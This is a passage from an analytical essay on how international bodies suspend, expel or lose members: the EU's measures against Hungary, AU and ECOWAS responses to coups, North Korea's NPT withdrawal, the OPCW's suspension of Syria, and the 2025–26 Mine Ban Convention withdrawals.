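Poland and Hungary could not have blocked those warnings, but the Council still failed to issue them. Many governments may have doubted that they had 22 votes, or seen little point in a warning when a veto would almost certainly block any penalty. The threat of a veto remained after Poland's government changed. In January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to take away Hungary's vote, and Slovakia was not itself under an Article 7 procedure.

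### Withholding money instead

In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The Commission notifies the government of its concerns, considers the reply and any remedies offered, and then proposes measures to the Council.

The Council decides by its ordinary qualified majority, 55% of the members (15 of 27) with 65% of the EU's population. Unlike under Article 7, the accused state can vote, but this makes little difference. Blocking a proposal on population takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and Poland and Hungary together have about 10%.

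Hungary and Poland could still delay the regulation by using their veto over the EU's seven-year budget. They blocked the budget in November 2020 and lifted their veto only after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not propose measures under the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary that April.

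The Commission proposed suspending 65% of the funding for three Hungarian development programmes, or about €7.4 billion. In December 2022 the Council found Hungary's proposed anti-corruption measures insufficient. It nevertheless reduced the share to 55%, or €6.3 billion, as 444's *Visszavonták a magyar feltételességi eljárást* (2026) recounts. The Council also barred new EU funding for the trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, shutting the universities' students and researchers out of EU exchange and research programmes.

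The Council lifted these measures on 13 October 2026, five weeks after the Magyar government notified the Commission of its reforms. By then only €4.2 billion was left to release, according to UNN's *Hungary could receive €4.2 billion from the EU*. Hungary had permanently lost about €2.1 billion because suspended funds lapse after a few years.

The regulation accounted for only about a quarter of the €16.4 billion that Magyar and the Commission had agreed in May to release in stages. About €10 billion came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which has its own conditions, and €2.2 billion depended on other requirements, such as academic freedom. Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei* reports that in October the Commission was still assessing the recovery money and withholding the €2.2 billion.

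Wigler (2023) compared the EU's tools against Hungary and Poland and judged Article 7 "a disappointing failure" and the budget conditions the most effective tool so far, though with important shortfalls. Later events support the judgement on Article 7 more clearly than the one on the budget conditions. Orbán made some concessions under financial pressure, including a new anti-corruption authority and a judicial reform in 2023, but most of the changes the EU wanted came only after he lost office. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat in the European Parliament, argues that he lost because the EU had stopped financing his system. The suspension of funds probably played some part, since Magyar campaigned on recovering the money. But the election came more than three years after the suspension, and many other things could have turned voters against a government that had been in power for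 16 years.

The accused government can also bargain over withheld money. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary under separate rules, citing the judicial reform. The release came one day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection.

### Should the EU be able to expel a member?

When the EU's governments and institutions were drafting the exit clause, the European Parliament wanted to add an expulsion clause. According to the FIREU Newsletter, the aim was to restore the balance of power between the Union and its members, since the exit clause let a state threaten to leave while the others could not threaten to expel it. The drafters left expulsion out, and the Wightman judgment treats it as a principle of EU law that no member can be forced to leave.

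Supporters of an expulsion power can point out that a government under scrutiny still votes on EU laws that bind the other members, can veto foreign policy and budgets, and receives money from the other members' taxpayers. Suspension could deal with most of this, but only if the other members can agree to use it.

The voting rule therefore matters more than the penalty. If expulsion required the same unanimity as a finding of breach, an ally that now blocks a member's suspension would also block its expulsion. A lower threshold might work, but every member would have to ratify the treaty change, including those most likely to face expulsion. A threshold low enough to overcome an ally's veto would also make suspension usable if applied to suspension, which weakens the case for adding expulsion.

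The most serious objection to expulsion is that it would harm the expelled state's citizens. Withdrawal brings an automatic loss of EU citizenship, according to a section heading in *Withdrawal from the European Union* (2023), and expulsion would presumably do the same. People would lose their right to live and work across the Union because of a government many had voted against. They would also lose the protection of EU law at home, whereas suspension keeps their government bound by it.

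The cases of Poland and Hungary strengthen this objection. If the other members had expelled Hungary in 2020, Magyar's government would have had to apply to rejoin, and any member could have vetoed the application. The opposing argument is that Hungary's partners had to wait almost eight years after the procedure began before voters removed Orbán, and nothing guaranteed that voters would do so.

If the EU could expel members, a government might also use expulsion to leave without a vote at home. Article 50 requires a state to decide to withdraw in line with its own constitution, and in the UK parliament had to pass an act before the prime minister could give notice. A government that wanted to leave but expected to lose such a vote could violate EU rules until the other members expelled it, and then blame them. This danger is hypothetical, and the other members could suspend the state instead.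 Greece in 1969 and Russia in 2022 also suggest that governments facing removal prefer to announce their own departure. But neither government risked losing a free vote on leaving, so these cases are a poor guide to what an elected government would do if most of its voters wanted to stay.

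## West Africa: suspension after coups and the departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger

The EU has never suspended a member's rights, but the African Union (AU) and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) routinely do so after military coups. The AU has 55 members and covers the whole continent. ECOWAS, a trade and security bloc founded in 1975, had 15 members until Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left in January 2025. Neither organisation's treaty provides for expulsion, so these three governments were not trying to leave before they could be expelled, as Greece and Russia were.

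### Who suspends, and by what vote

Article 30 of the Constitutive Act of the African Union (2000) bars governments that "come to power through unconstitutional means" from the Union's activities, but the country remains a member. Under Article 25 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (2007, excerpted in the African Court's *Imposing sanctions in cases of an unconstitutional change of government*), the suspension takes effect immediately and the state must still meet its obligations to the Union.

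A coup is much easier to prove than the EU's "serious and persistent breach". The AU's rules also cover an incumbent who refuses to leave office after losing a free election, but PolGeoNow's *AU Suspensions at All-time High* (2023) finds that the AU consistently overlooks leaders who stay in power unconstitutionally.

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 members elected by the AU's Assembly, decides whether to suspend a country. Under the *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, it acts by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members voting. Ten members make a quorum, so seven votes can be enough.

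An accused state has only a limited right to be heard. If it sits on the Council, it may present its case but must then leave the room. Under the protocol, other states are guaranteed an invitation only to open meetings, and the Council's meetings are normally closed. Most of the suspended governments have complained that the Council neither admitted nor heard them when it formally discussed their countries, according to *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. The Council has also met suspended governments informally since April 2023, 18 times by February 2026, but only after suspending them.

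Article 77 of the revised ECOWAS treaty lets the heads of state punish a member that fails to meet its obligations, with measures that range from stopping new loans to suspending its vote and its participation. They decide by consensus unless a later protocol sets a different voting rule for the subject.

ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012) adds a procedure for imposing sanctions. The head of the ECOWAS Commission notifies the accused state, which has 30 days to comply or present a defence. The Commission takes up to 30 more days to check the facts, and the members' ministers then set a final deadline before the heads of state impose any sanctions. The state cannot appeal to the ECOWAS court. The act lists 15 political sanctions, the last of which is military force, and generally requires ECOWAS to apply sanctions in increasing order of severity.

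A member that wants to leave ECOWAS must give one year's written notice under Article 91 of the treaty. It must comply with the treaty during that year and can withdraw the notice before the year ends.

### From the coups to the exit

Soldiers seized power in Mali in August 2020 and again in May 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS suspended Mali and Burkina Faso and pressed all three governments to hold elections.

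ECOWAS went further against Mali in January 2022, after the military government proposed delaying elections for years. *Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso's withdrawal from ECOWAS* (Svicevic, 2024) reports that the other members recalled their ambassadors, closed their borders with Mali, froze its state assets and stopped financial and commercial transactions. ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions that July, when Mali committed to a timetable with a presidential vote in February 2024.

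ECOWAS reacted faster to the coup in Niger. Within a week its leaders had closed borders, frozen assets and threatened to use force unless the soldiers restored President Mohamed Bazoum by 6 August. This left no time for the 30-day reply in the 2012 act. ECOWAS also departed from the act's order of severity, since it had threatened force, the last sanction on the list, but had still not formally suspended Niger by November, as an Institute for Security Studies article in Daily Maverick noted.

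The Institute for Security Studies credits a mix of military threats and dialogue with earlier results in Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012, Burkina Faso in 2015 and The Gambia in 2017. In 2023, however, the AU's Peace and Security Council did not support an intervention in Niger, and neighbouring Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, sided with Niger. The three countries signed a mutual defence pact on 16 September that created the Alliance of Sahel States, and ECOWAS never sent troops.

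On 28 January 2024 the three governments jointly announced that they were leaving ECOWAS "with immediate effect". They accused it of serving foreign powers and of failing to protect its members. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger four weeks later, but the three did not reverse their decision.

### Could they leave at once?

Mali argued that it was not bound by the treaty's one-year notice period. Dawn's *Mali not bound by one year period to exit West African bloc* reports a letter in which Mali's foreign ministry said ECOWAS had made the treaty "inoperative" by closing borders in 2022 and cutting the country off from the sea.

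The complaint has some substance. Free movement of goods and people is one of the treaty's main aims, and neither Article 77 nor the 2012 act mentions closing borders to trade, although both lists of sanctions are open-ended. But a breach by ECOWAS would not have justified an immediate exit. Article 92 of the treaty applies the Vienna Convention to members' rights and obligations, and under the Convention a state specially affected by a breach may suspend a treaty but not end it. Mali had also stayed in ECOWAS for two years after the border closure, and under Article 45 of the Convention a state cannot rely on a breach if its conduct shows that it accepted the treaty's continuation.

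Svicevic concludes that the three states had the right to leave, even while suspended, but had to wait a year. In March 2024 he found that ECOWAS had noted their withdrawal without addressing the claim that it took effect immediately. ECOWAS then applied Article 91 in practice and recognised the exit on 29 January 2025. It had also offered them six more months to reconsider, which the treaty does not require, and they let that period run out in July 2025.

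The one-year notice period mattered more to people who crossed the borders to work or trade than to the governments, which ECOWAS had already shut out of its meetings. AllAfrica's *West Africa* reported that when the year ended, ECOWAS asked its 12 remaining members to keep recognising the three countries' passports and trading with them until further notice. In the summer of 2025, goods were still crossing without customs duties, and the right to settle still applied. But ECOWAS dismissed its officials from the three countries, who had to leave their posts by the end of September, according to AllAfrica.

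A permanent agreement has been slow to follow. The three countries' foreign ministers first held consultations with the president of the ECOWAS Commission in Bamako in May 2025, but ministers from both blocs did not meet until October 2026, in Dakar. There they agreed to set up working groups to prepare a cooperation agreement. *ECOWAS and AES to Set Up Working Groups for Cooperation Agreement* (Kryshtovskyi, 2026) lists free movement, trade and counter-terrorism as the subjects, and notes that the two sides did not present the talks as negotiations on a return to membership. The two sides set no date for the next meeting.

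### Did suspension drive them out?

Suspension alone explains little of why Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS. The AU also suspended them over the coups, but all three have remained members and kept attending its informal consultations. ECOWAS also suspended Guinea after soldiers took power there in September 2021, but it did not close borders with Guinea or threaten to invade, and Guinea stayed.

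The border closures and the threat against Niger, which ECOWAS added to suspension, are a more likely explanation for the departures. The three states formed their alliance only after the threat, and Mali cited the border closure in its letter. This explanation fits Burkina Faso less well, because ECOWAS never closed its borders. But Burkina Faso had reason to fear that it would be next, and it had just promised to defend the other two.

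There is also good evidence that the governments wanted to leave ECOWAS for their own reasons. Mali had postponed its promised presidential election and announced its exit a week before the original election date. Outside ECOWAS, it no longer had to answer to its neighbours for the delay. All three had also left the G5 Sahel, a regional security group that had not suspended them. Mali left in 2022, and Burkina Faso and Niger left in December 2023. And if the sanctions had been the main grievance, lifting them should have made a return more likely.

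*ECOWAS, AES Commit to Cooperation and Mutual Respect Despite Split* (Ejime, 2026) points out that all three states still belong to the West African monetary union and use the CFA franc, a currency with close ties to France, although they have wholly or partly cut diplomatic and military ties with France. They may have stayed because replacing a currency is far more disruptive than giving up seats in an organisation that had already suspended them. A quarrel with ECOWAS in particular, rather than with regional integration, seems a less likely reason, because the monetary union had also joined the 2022 sanctions against Mali.

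The two readings are partly compatible. The governments wanted to avoid elections, which gave them a lasting reason to leave and probably explains why concessions did not bring them back. The threat of force better explains the timing and why the three governments left together. Without it, they might have stayed in ECOWAS as suspended members, as they have in the AU.

### How AU suspensions end

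The AU's Peace and Security Council handled 22 cases between 2005 and 2022 and suspended the state in 91% of them, according to a rough count in the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU prepares to wield the stick with more rigorous sanctions*. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d'état continues to surge*, roughly count eleven coups in nine countries from 2020 to the end of 2025. The AU suspended eight of the nine countries.

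| Country | Most recent suspension | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2021 | Suspended |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Restored January 2026, after the coup leader won an election |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Suspended |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | Suspended |
| Niger | August 2023 | Suspended |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Restored April 2025, after the coup leader won an election |
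| Madagascar | October 2025 | Suspended |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Suspended |

The AU made an exception for Chad, which it did not suspend after the army installed the dead president's son in April 2021. PolGeoNow suggests that this was because the AU thought Chad's army was too important to the fight against jihadist groups.

Earlier suspensions ended sooner than Guinea's latest, which lasted more than four years. Sudan's 2019 suspension ended within months, and Burkina Faso's in 2015 was also brief. According to a column in Creamer Media's *From coup to campaign trail* (2025), the 12 regimes that seized power between July 2000 and December 2018 lasted nine and a half months on average.

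The recent returns of Guinea and Gabon both conflict with the AU's own standards. Article 25(4) of the democracy charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore constitutional order. Guinea is a party to the charter and Gabon is not, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) notes. In February 2026 AU members elected Gabon, whose government began with a coup, to the Peace and Security Council, which decides whether to suspend member states.

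Dersso and Shewadeg argue that such readmissions restore the incentive for coups, because an officer can expect to keep both power and recognition if he holds an election. But the AU has little else to offer a government that will not give up power. Serugo and Kahombo, in *Taking Stock of African Union’s Sanctions against Unconstitutional Change of Government*, found that even before these cases the AU mostly failed to restore ousted governments, and that the new rulers usually stayed in power through later elections. They still count the return to constitutional rule as a partial success.

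Whether suspension deters coups is uncertain. The Institute for Security Studies credits the AU's policy with much of the fall in coups, from 1.6 a year in the 1990s to 0.8 a year between 2000 and 2019. But the end of the Cold War and the spread of elections could also explain much of that fall. The rate then rose to about 1.8 a year from 2020 to 2025, although the AU still suspended nearly every country that had a coup.

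Suspension worked much better in a case of unpaid dues than it has against coups. The AU barred South Sudan from its meetings in June 2020 for not paying its dues, and PolGeoNow found that the government paid more than $9 million within two weeks. South Sudan only had to pay money to regain its seat, while a coup leader would have to give up power to comply with the rules.

### Honduras and Nicaragua

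The charter of the Organization of American States (OAS) requires the votes of two-thirds of the member states to suspend a government, as Hardt and Sasley record. In July 2009, days after soldiers had flown President Manuel Zelaya out of Honduras, the members suspended the country by 33 votes to none. Honduras returned in June 2011, after an election and an agreement that let Zelaya come home. Before the suspension, the new rulers had tried to withdraw, but the OAS would not accept a withdrawal from a government it did not recognise. ECOWAS, by contrast, accepted notice from three military governments.

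Nicaragua gave notice of withdrawal from the Organization of American States (OAS) in November 2021, after the OAS had declared that the election that kept President Daniel Ortega in power lacked democratic legitimacy. The OAS never suspended Nicaragua, which left two years later when the notice period ended. Ortega controlled the state and the OAS recognised no rival government abroad, so nobody could dispute his right to give notice.

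## Weapons treaties: why expelling a violator can defeat the purpose

When Nicaragua left the OAS, its government gave up its seat and escaped some criticism. A state that leaves a weapons treaty gains more, because the ban no longer binds it and inspectors usually lose their right to visit. If the other parties expelled a state as punishment for building a banned weapon, they would release it from the same obligations.

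A state that violated the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has about 190 parties, would gain from being expelled. Article II, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids all parties except the five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires the same parties to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so expulsion would end both duties.

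An expelled state would lose its claim to the help with civilian nuclear energy that Article IV promises to members, and Article III forbids the remaining parties to sell it nuclear material or equipment without safeguards. But a government that risks discovery to build a bomb has presumably accepted those losses already, and expelling it would deprive its neighbours of the inspections.

The NPT has no expulsion clause. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would allow the other parties to end the treaty between themselves and a violator, but only if they all agreed.

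Expelling a violator releases it from the ban, but this matters less if it was ignoring the ban anyway. The main benefit of keeping such a state in the treaty is that the other members keep a legal basis for demanding inspections and for holding its next government to the ban. That legal basis has been of very little use in North Korea but has helped a good deal in Syria.

### "Extraordinary events"

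Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

The wording of the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) find that the NPT's drafters kept the older text and added that a withdrawing state must notify the Security Council and state its reasons. These additions give the Council, the only body that can impose binding sanctions on any state, three months to act before the withdrawal takes effect.

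The IMF lets a member leave without giving a reason. Article X requires a reason but lets the departing state judge it, since the test is what that state "decides". *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) discusses a nearly identical clause. It suggests that the treaty's organisation could comment on a state's reasons, but would have to accept that each state interprets its supreme interests in its own way.

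The events must at least concern the treaty's subject, so a state could not properly cite a trade dispute, but the clause still allows a wide range of reasons. In 2002 the United States used the same wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and a world that had changed since the Soviet collapse. These were gradual developments, and the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a survey of exit clauses, recounts Bush's reasons and recommends this clause for an AI treaty.

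Three months is also a short notice period. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, even four months falls at the 28th percentile. (Finke gives the NPT's own period as six months, but the treaty says three.)

### North Korea's last day

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted full inspections only in 1992. The inspectors soon suspected that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing US-South Korean military exercises and alleged bias by the IAEA. On 11 June, the day before the notice was due to take effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

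The suspension lasted nine and a half years. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in December North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave. On 10 January 2003 it declared the suspension over. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day.

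Article X of the NPT does not provide for pausing a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice, but a state that does so must start again if it later decides to leave. The NPT is older than the Vienna Convention, so this rule applies only as far as it reflects customary law. North Korea could also argue that a state that may cancel its withdrawal may postpone it. If so, however, any government could serve almost all of its notice period once and then keep a permanent right to leave overnight, and the three-month period would no longer give the Security Council time to react.

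This objection is convincing, but it only delays North Korea's exit until April 2003. By then its January announcement had been public for three months, and North Korea had not retracted it. Anyone who thinks North Korea is still a party has to argue that the notice was void altogether, either because the events it cited do not fall under Article X or because a state in breach may not leave to escape the consequences. On the first argument, Finke reports that the 2003 announcement cited hostile US policy and an IAEA resolution, which are at least related to nuclear weapons. The second argument has no basis in the treaty's text.

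The other parties have never settled whether North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of them do not recognise the withdrawal, according to Finke, and the United States is among those that consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to debate its status. The UN had left Indonesia's status similarly vague, which made it easy for Indonesia to return. North Korea has shown no wish to return, so the main benefit of leaving its status vague is that nobody has endorsed the way it counted the notice period for withdrawal.

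North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could do so because its authority comes from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. The Council can therefore still sanction a state that has left a weapons treaty, unless a permanent member protects that state. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

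### Making exit more expensive

After 2003 some governments, mostly Western, looked for ways to discourage others from following North Korea. They proposed that a state should remain liable for any breach it committed as a member. This largely restates the Vienna Convention's rule on accrued obligations, and the Security Council affirmed the principle in Resolution 1887 in September 2009. A more ambitious proposal would make a departing state return the nuclear material and equipment it had obtained as a member. The resolution encouraged exporting countries to reserve the right to reclaim such goods when they sell them.

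A government can use its membership to obtain reactors, fuel and training for peaceful purposes, then leave on three months' notice and use them to make weapons. Requiring it to return the equipment would close this loophole, but would have recovered little from North Korea, which had itself built the reactor that made its plutonium.

Many developing countries objected that these proposals would restrict a sovereign right without amending the treaty. Amending the NPT is close to impossible. Article VIII requires the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's governing board, and a similar set of states must then ratify the amendment. Even then it binds only the parties that ratify it, so a government thinking of leaving could decline to do so. Export contracts work better because the buyer has to accept the return clause before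 it gets the reactor. But if the buyer later refuses to hand the reactor back, the seller has a good legal claim and no obvious way to enforce it.

### A treaty that forbids expulsion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, explicitly rules out expulsion. Article VIII makes every party a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, and adds that a party "shall not be deprived of its membership". A member can still withdraw on 90 days' notice, under a clause much like the NPT's.

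Under *Article XII*, the other members can take a series of lesser measures. The 41-member Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If it fails, the Council can recommend action to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. The Conference may then restrict or suspend the state's "rights and privileges" until it takes the action needed to comply. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, to the members. It must refer especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If either OPCW body cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto.

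Dorn and Scott report that the negotiators tried to agree on a list of sanctions but dropped it because some governments wanted to keep the response flexible. The text also has no procedure to ensure that a suspected state is treated fairly before the members decide that it has broken the rules. Dorn and Scott attribute this to lack of time, since the United States opposed giving the organisation any power to rule on violations until the last minute. A suspected state does receive a specific request and a deadline, which Russia did not get from the Council of Europe in 2022.

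Dorn and Scott also think the Conference could recommend sanctions against a state that left the Convention and then acquired chemical weapons, because the clause on collective measures is not limited to members. If they are right, leaving protects a violator less than it seems to. But the Conference can only recommend such measures, so each member would decide for itself whether to apply them.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

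Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under Western pressure after alleged gas attacks, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW later suspected that there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). A joint investigation with the UN found Syrian forces responsible for several attacks between 2014 and 2017. In April 2020 a new OPCW team, which the members had created to identify perpetrators, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in one week in March 2017. Two of the attacks used sarin, a nerve agent. In the third, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital.

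On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind these attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in any OPCW body, "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, notes that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, so it had more opportunity to answer its accusers than Russia had in Strasbourg.

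*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) records that Syria was the first member to have its rights suspended since the OPCW began work in 1997. The broadcaster DW gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, so the suspension had the support of 85% of the votes cast but only 45% of the 193 members. A rule requiring two-thirds of the whole membership would have blocked it, as it would have blocked Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council.

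According to a UN meeting summary, a critic of the decision complained in the Security Council that it broke the OPCW's longstanding practice of consensus. Under the Convention, the Conference must seek consensus first but can vote if that fails. If consensus were compulsory, the accused state or any friendly state could block every sanction.

The suspension did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government, which was fighting a civil war and had little need for a vote in The Hague, to make a full declaration. In November 2023 the Conference found that Syria still possessed chemical weapons and adopted collective measures to restrict chemical transfers to it (OPCW, 2023). These measures did not produce a full declaration either.

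Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. A change of government does not alter a state's treaty obligations, so the new authorities under Ahmad al-Sharaa inherited Syria's duties and its suspension. They opened sites and records to inspectors from March 2025. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) welcomed the chance of a working relationship after "more than 11 years of obstruction". In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria amended its original declaration.

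Under the 2021 decision, the Conference was to restore Syria's rights only once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure on the 2020 list. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference got around this condition by authorising the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW's staff had raised were still open at the end of June, according to Abdulghany. Qatar proposed the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

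The relaxation was probably right. The original condition would have punished the new government for secrets that Assad's officials had kept, some of which it may never reconstruct. It was also stricter than the Convention, which allows a suspension to last until the state "undertakes the necessary action". That need not mean completing the action. Still, the members gave up some leverage while most of the issues were unresolved, and another suspended state will surely cite the case, whatever the decision says about precedent.

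If the OPCW had been able to expel Syria in 2021, inspectors would have had to wait after Assad's fall for the new government to join, declare its weapons and negotiate access, at a time when nobody knew who controlled the stockpile. The result might still not have been very different. Sharaa wanted good relations with the West and would probably have rejoined, and a 2013 Security Council resolution obliged Syria to give up its chemical weapons whether or not it belonged to the OPCW. Syria's continued membership did nothing to restrain Assad and was useful only after he fell.

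### Law-abiding states leave too

Five states left the 1997 Mine Ban Convention in 2025 and 2026, and none had a violation to hide. The convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Russia never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, and two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to leave too.

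Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention requires a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons, but not to show that "extraordinary events" have occurred. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Their parliaments had approved withdrawal by large majorities, in Finland's case by 157 votes to 18. No government reversed its decision during the notice period, despite appeals from the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross.

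Even after the six months, Finland had to buy or make new mines before it could deploy any, because it had destroyed about a million after joining in 2012. Destroying stockpiles protects a disarmament treaty in a way that its exit clause cannot, because a state that has only stopped making a weapon can rearm sooner than one that has also destroyed its stocks.

The Mine Ban Convention also restricts withdrawal in wartime. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has a similar rule.

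| Treaty | Notice period | Reasons the state must give | Exit during armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events | No special rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Convention | 6 months | Full explanation | Delayed until the conflict ends |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events | State stays bound while in the conflict |

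The wartime rule keeps the ban in force when a government is most tempted to drop it and civilians most need it. It also gives governments a reason to leave early. A state that fears an invasion has to give notice of withdrawal at least six months before the fighting starts, and the five European states near Russia did so while they were at peace.

### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine, a party to the Mine Ban Convention since 2006, had not withdrawn before it was at war. Russia, which is not a party, was using mines against it on a huge scale. In November 2024 the United States, which is also not a party, agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the Convention forbids Ukraine to acquire. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under Article 20 a withdrawal could not take effect until the war was over. In July Ukraine instead notified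 the UN that it was suspending the operation of the Convention.

Ukraine claimed to be free of its duties while it remained a party, the reverse of what the OPCW did to Syria. Several other parties objected that the Convention does not allow a party to do this.

Ukraine cannot rely on Russia's conduct as a breach of the Mine Ban Convention, since Russia never joined it. Its best argument is the rule on fundamental change of circumstances in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed its remaining obligations. Ukraine can argue that it gave up its mines when a full-scale Russian invasion seemed out of the question. It can also argue that the Mine Ban Convention is unfair because it binds the victim of aggression but not the aggressor.

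The legal case against the suspension is stronger than the case for it. The treaty has a rule about leaving during a war, so its drafters plainly foresaw one, and a suspension with immediate effect would make that rule pointless. Ukraine's obligation is also the same as before the invasion, although it has become far more burdensome to keep. The Vienna Convention's three-month wait for objections would normally apply too, though Ukraine could reasonably claim the exception for special urgency.

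No court has ruled on whether Ukraine may suspend the Mine Ban Convention, and the other parties can do little about the suspension. The convention lets them seek clarification and send a fact-finding mission, but not suspend or expel a member. Expulsion would be a poor response anyway, because it would permanently release Ukraine from the ban. On the objectors' reading the ban still binds Ukraine, and even on Ukraine's own reading it will apply again when the suspension ends.

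## Voluntary schemes without a treaty: diamonds, oil and mining revenues, and chemicals

The dispute over Ukraine's landmines is about whether a treaty still binds Ukraine, but many international schemes are not based on a treaty. Governments or companies join by choice, promise to meet a common standard, and can stop without breaking international law. The main objection to expelling states from weapons treaties is that expulsion frees them from their duties. That objection is much weaker for voluntary schemes, because participants could drop their duties anyway. Participants that are removed lose the benefits of membership, which range from access to almost the whole world market in rough diamonds to practically nothing.

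### A market closed to outsiders

Rebel movements in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries funded their wars in the 1990s partly by selling rough (uncut) diamonds. These "conflict diamonds" made up as much as 15% of world production, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) by the KP Civil Society Coalition, which represents the campaign groups in the scheme. Diamond companies and producing countries feared a consumer boycott, so they joined campaigners and other governments in setting up the Kimberley Process, named after the South African town where they first met in 2000. It began certifying diamonds in January 2003. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) reports that by December 2026 it had 60 participants representing 86 countries, since the EU counts as one.

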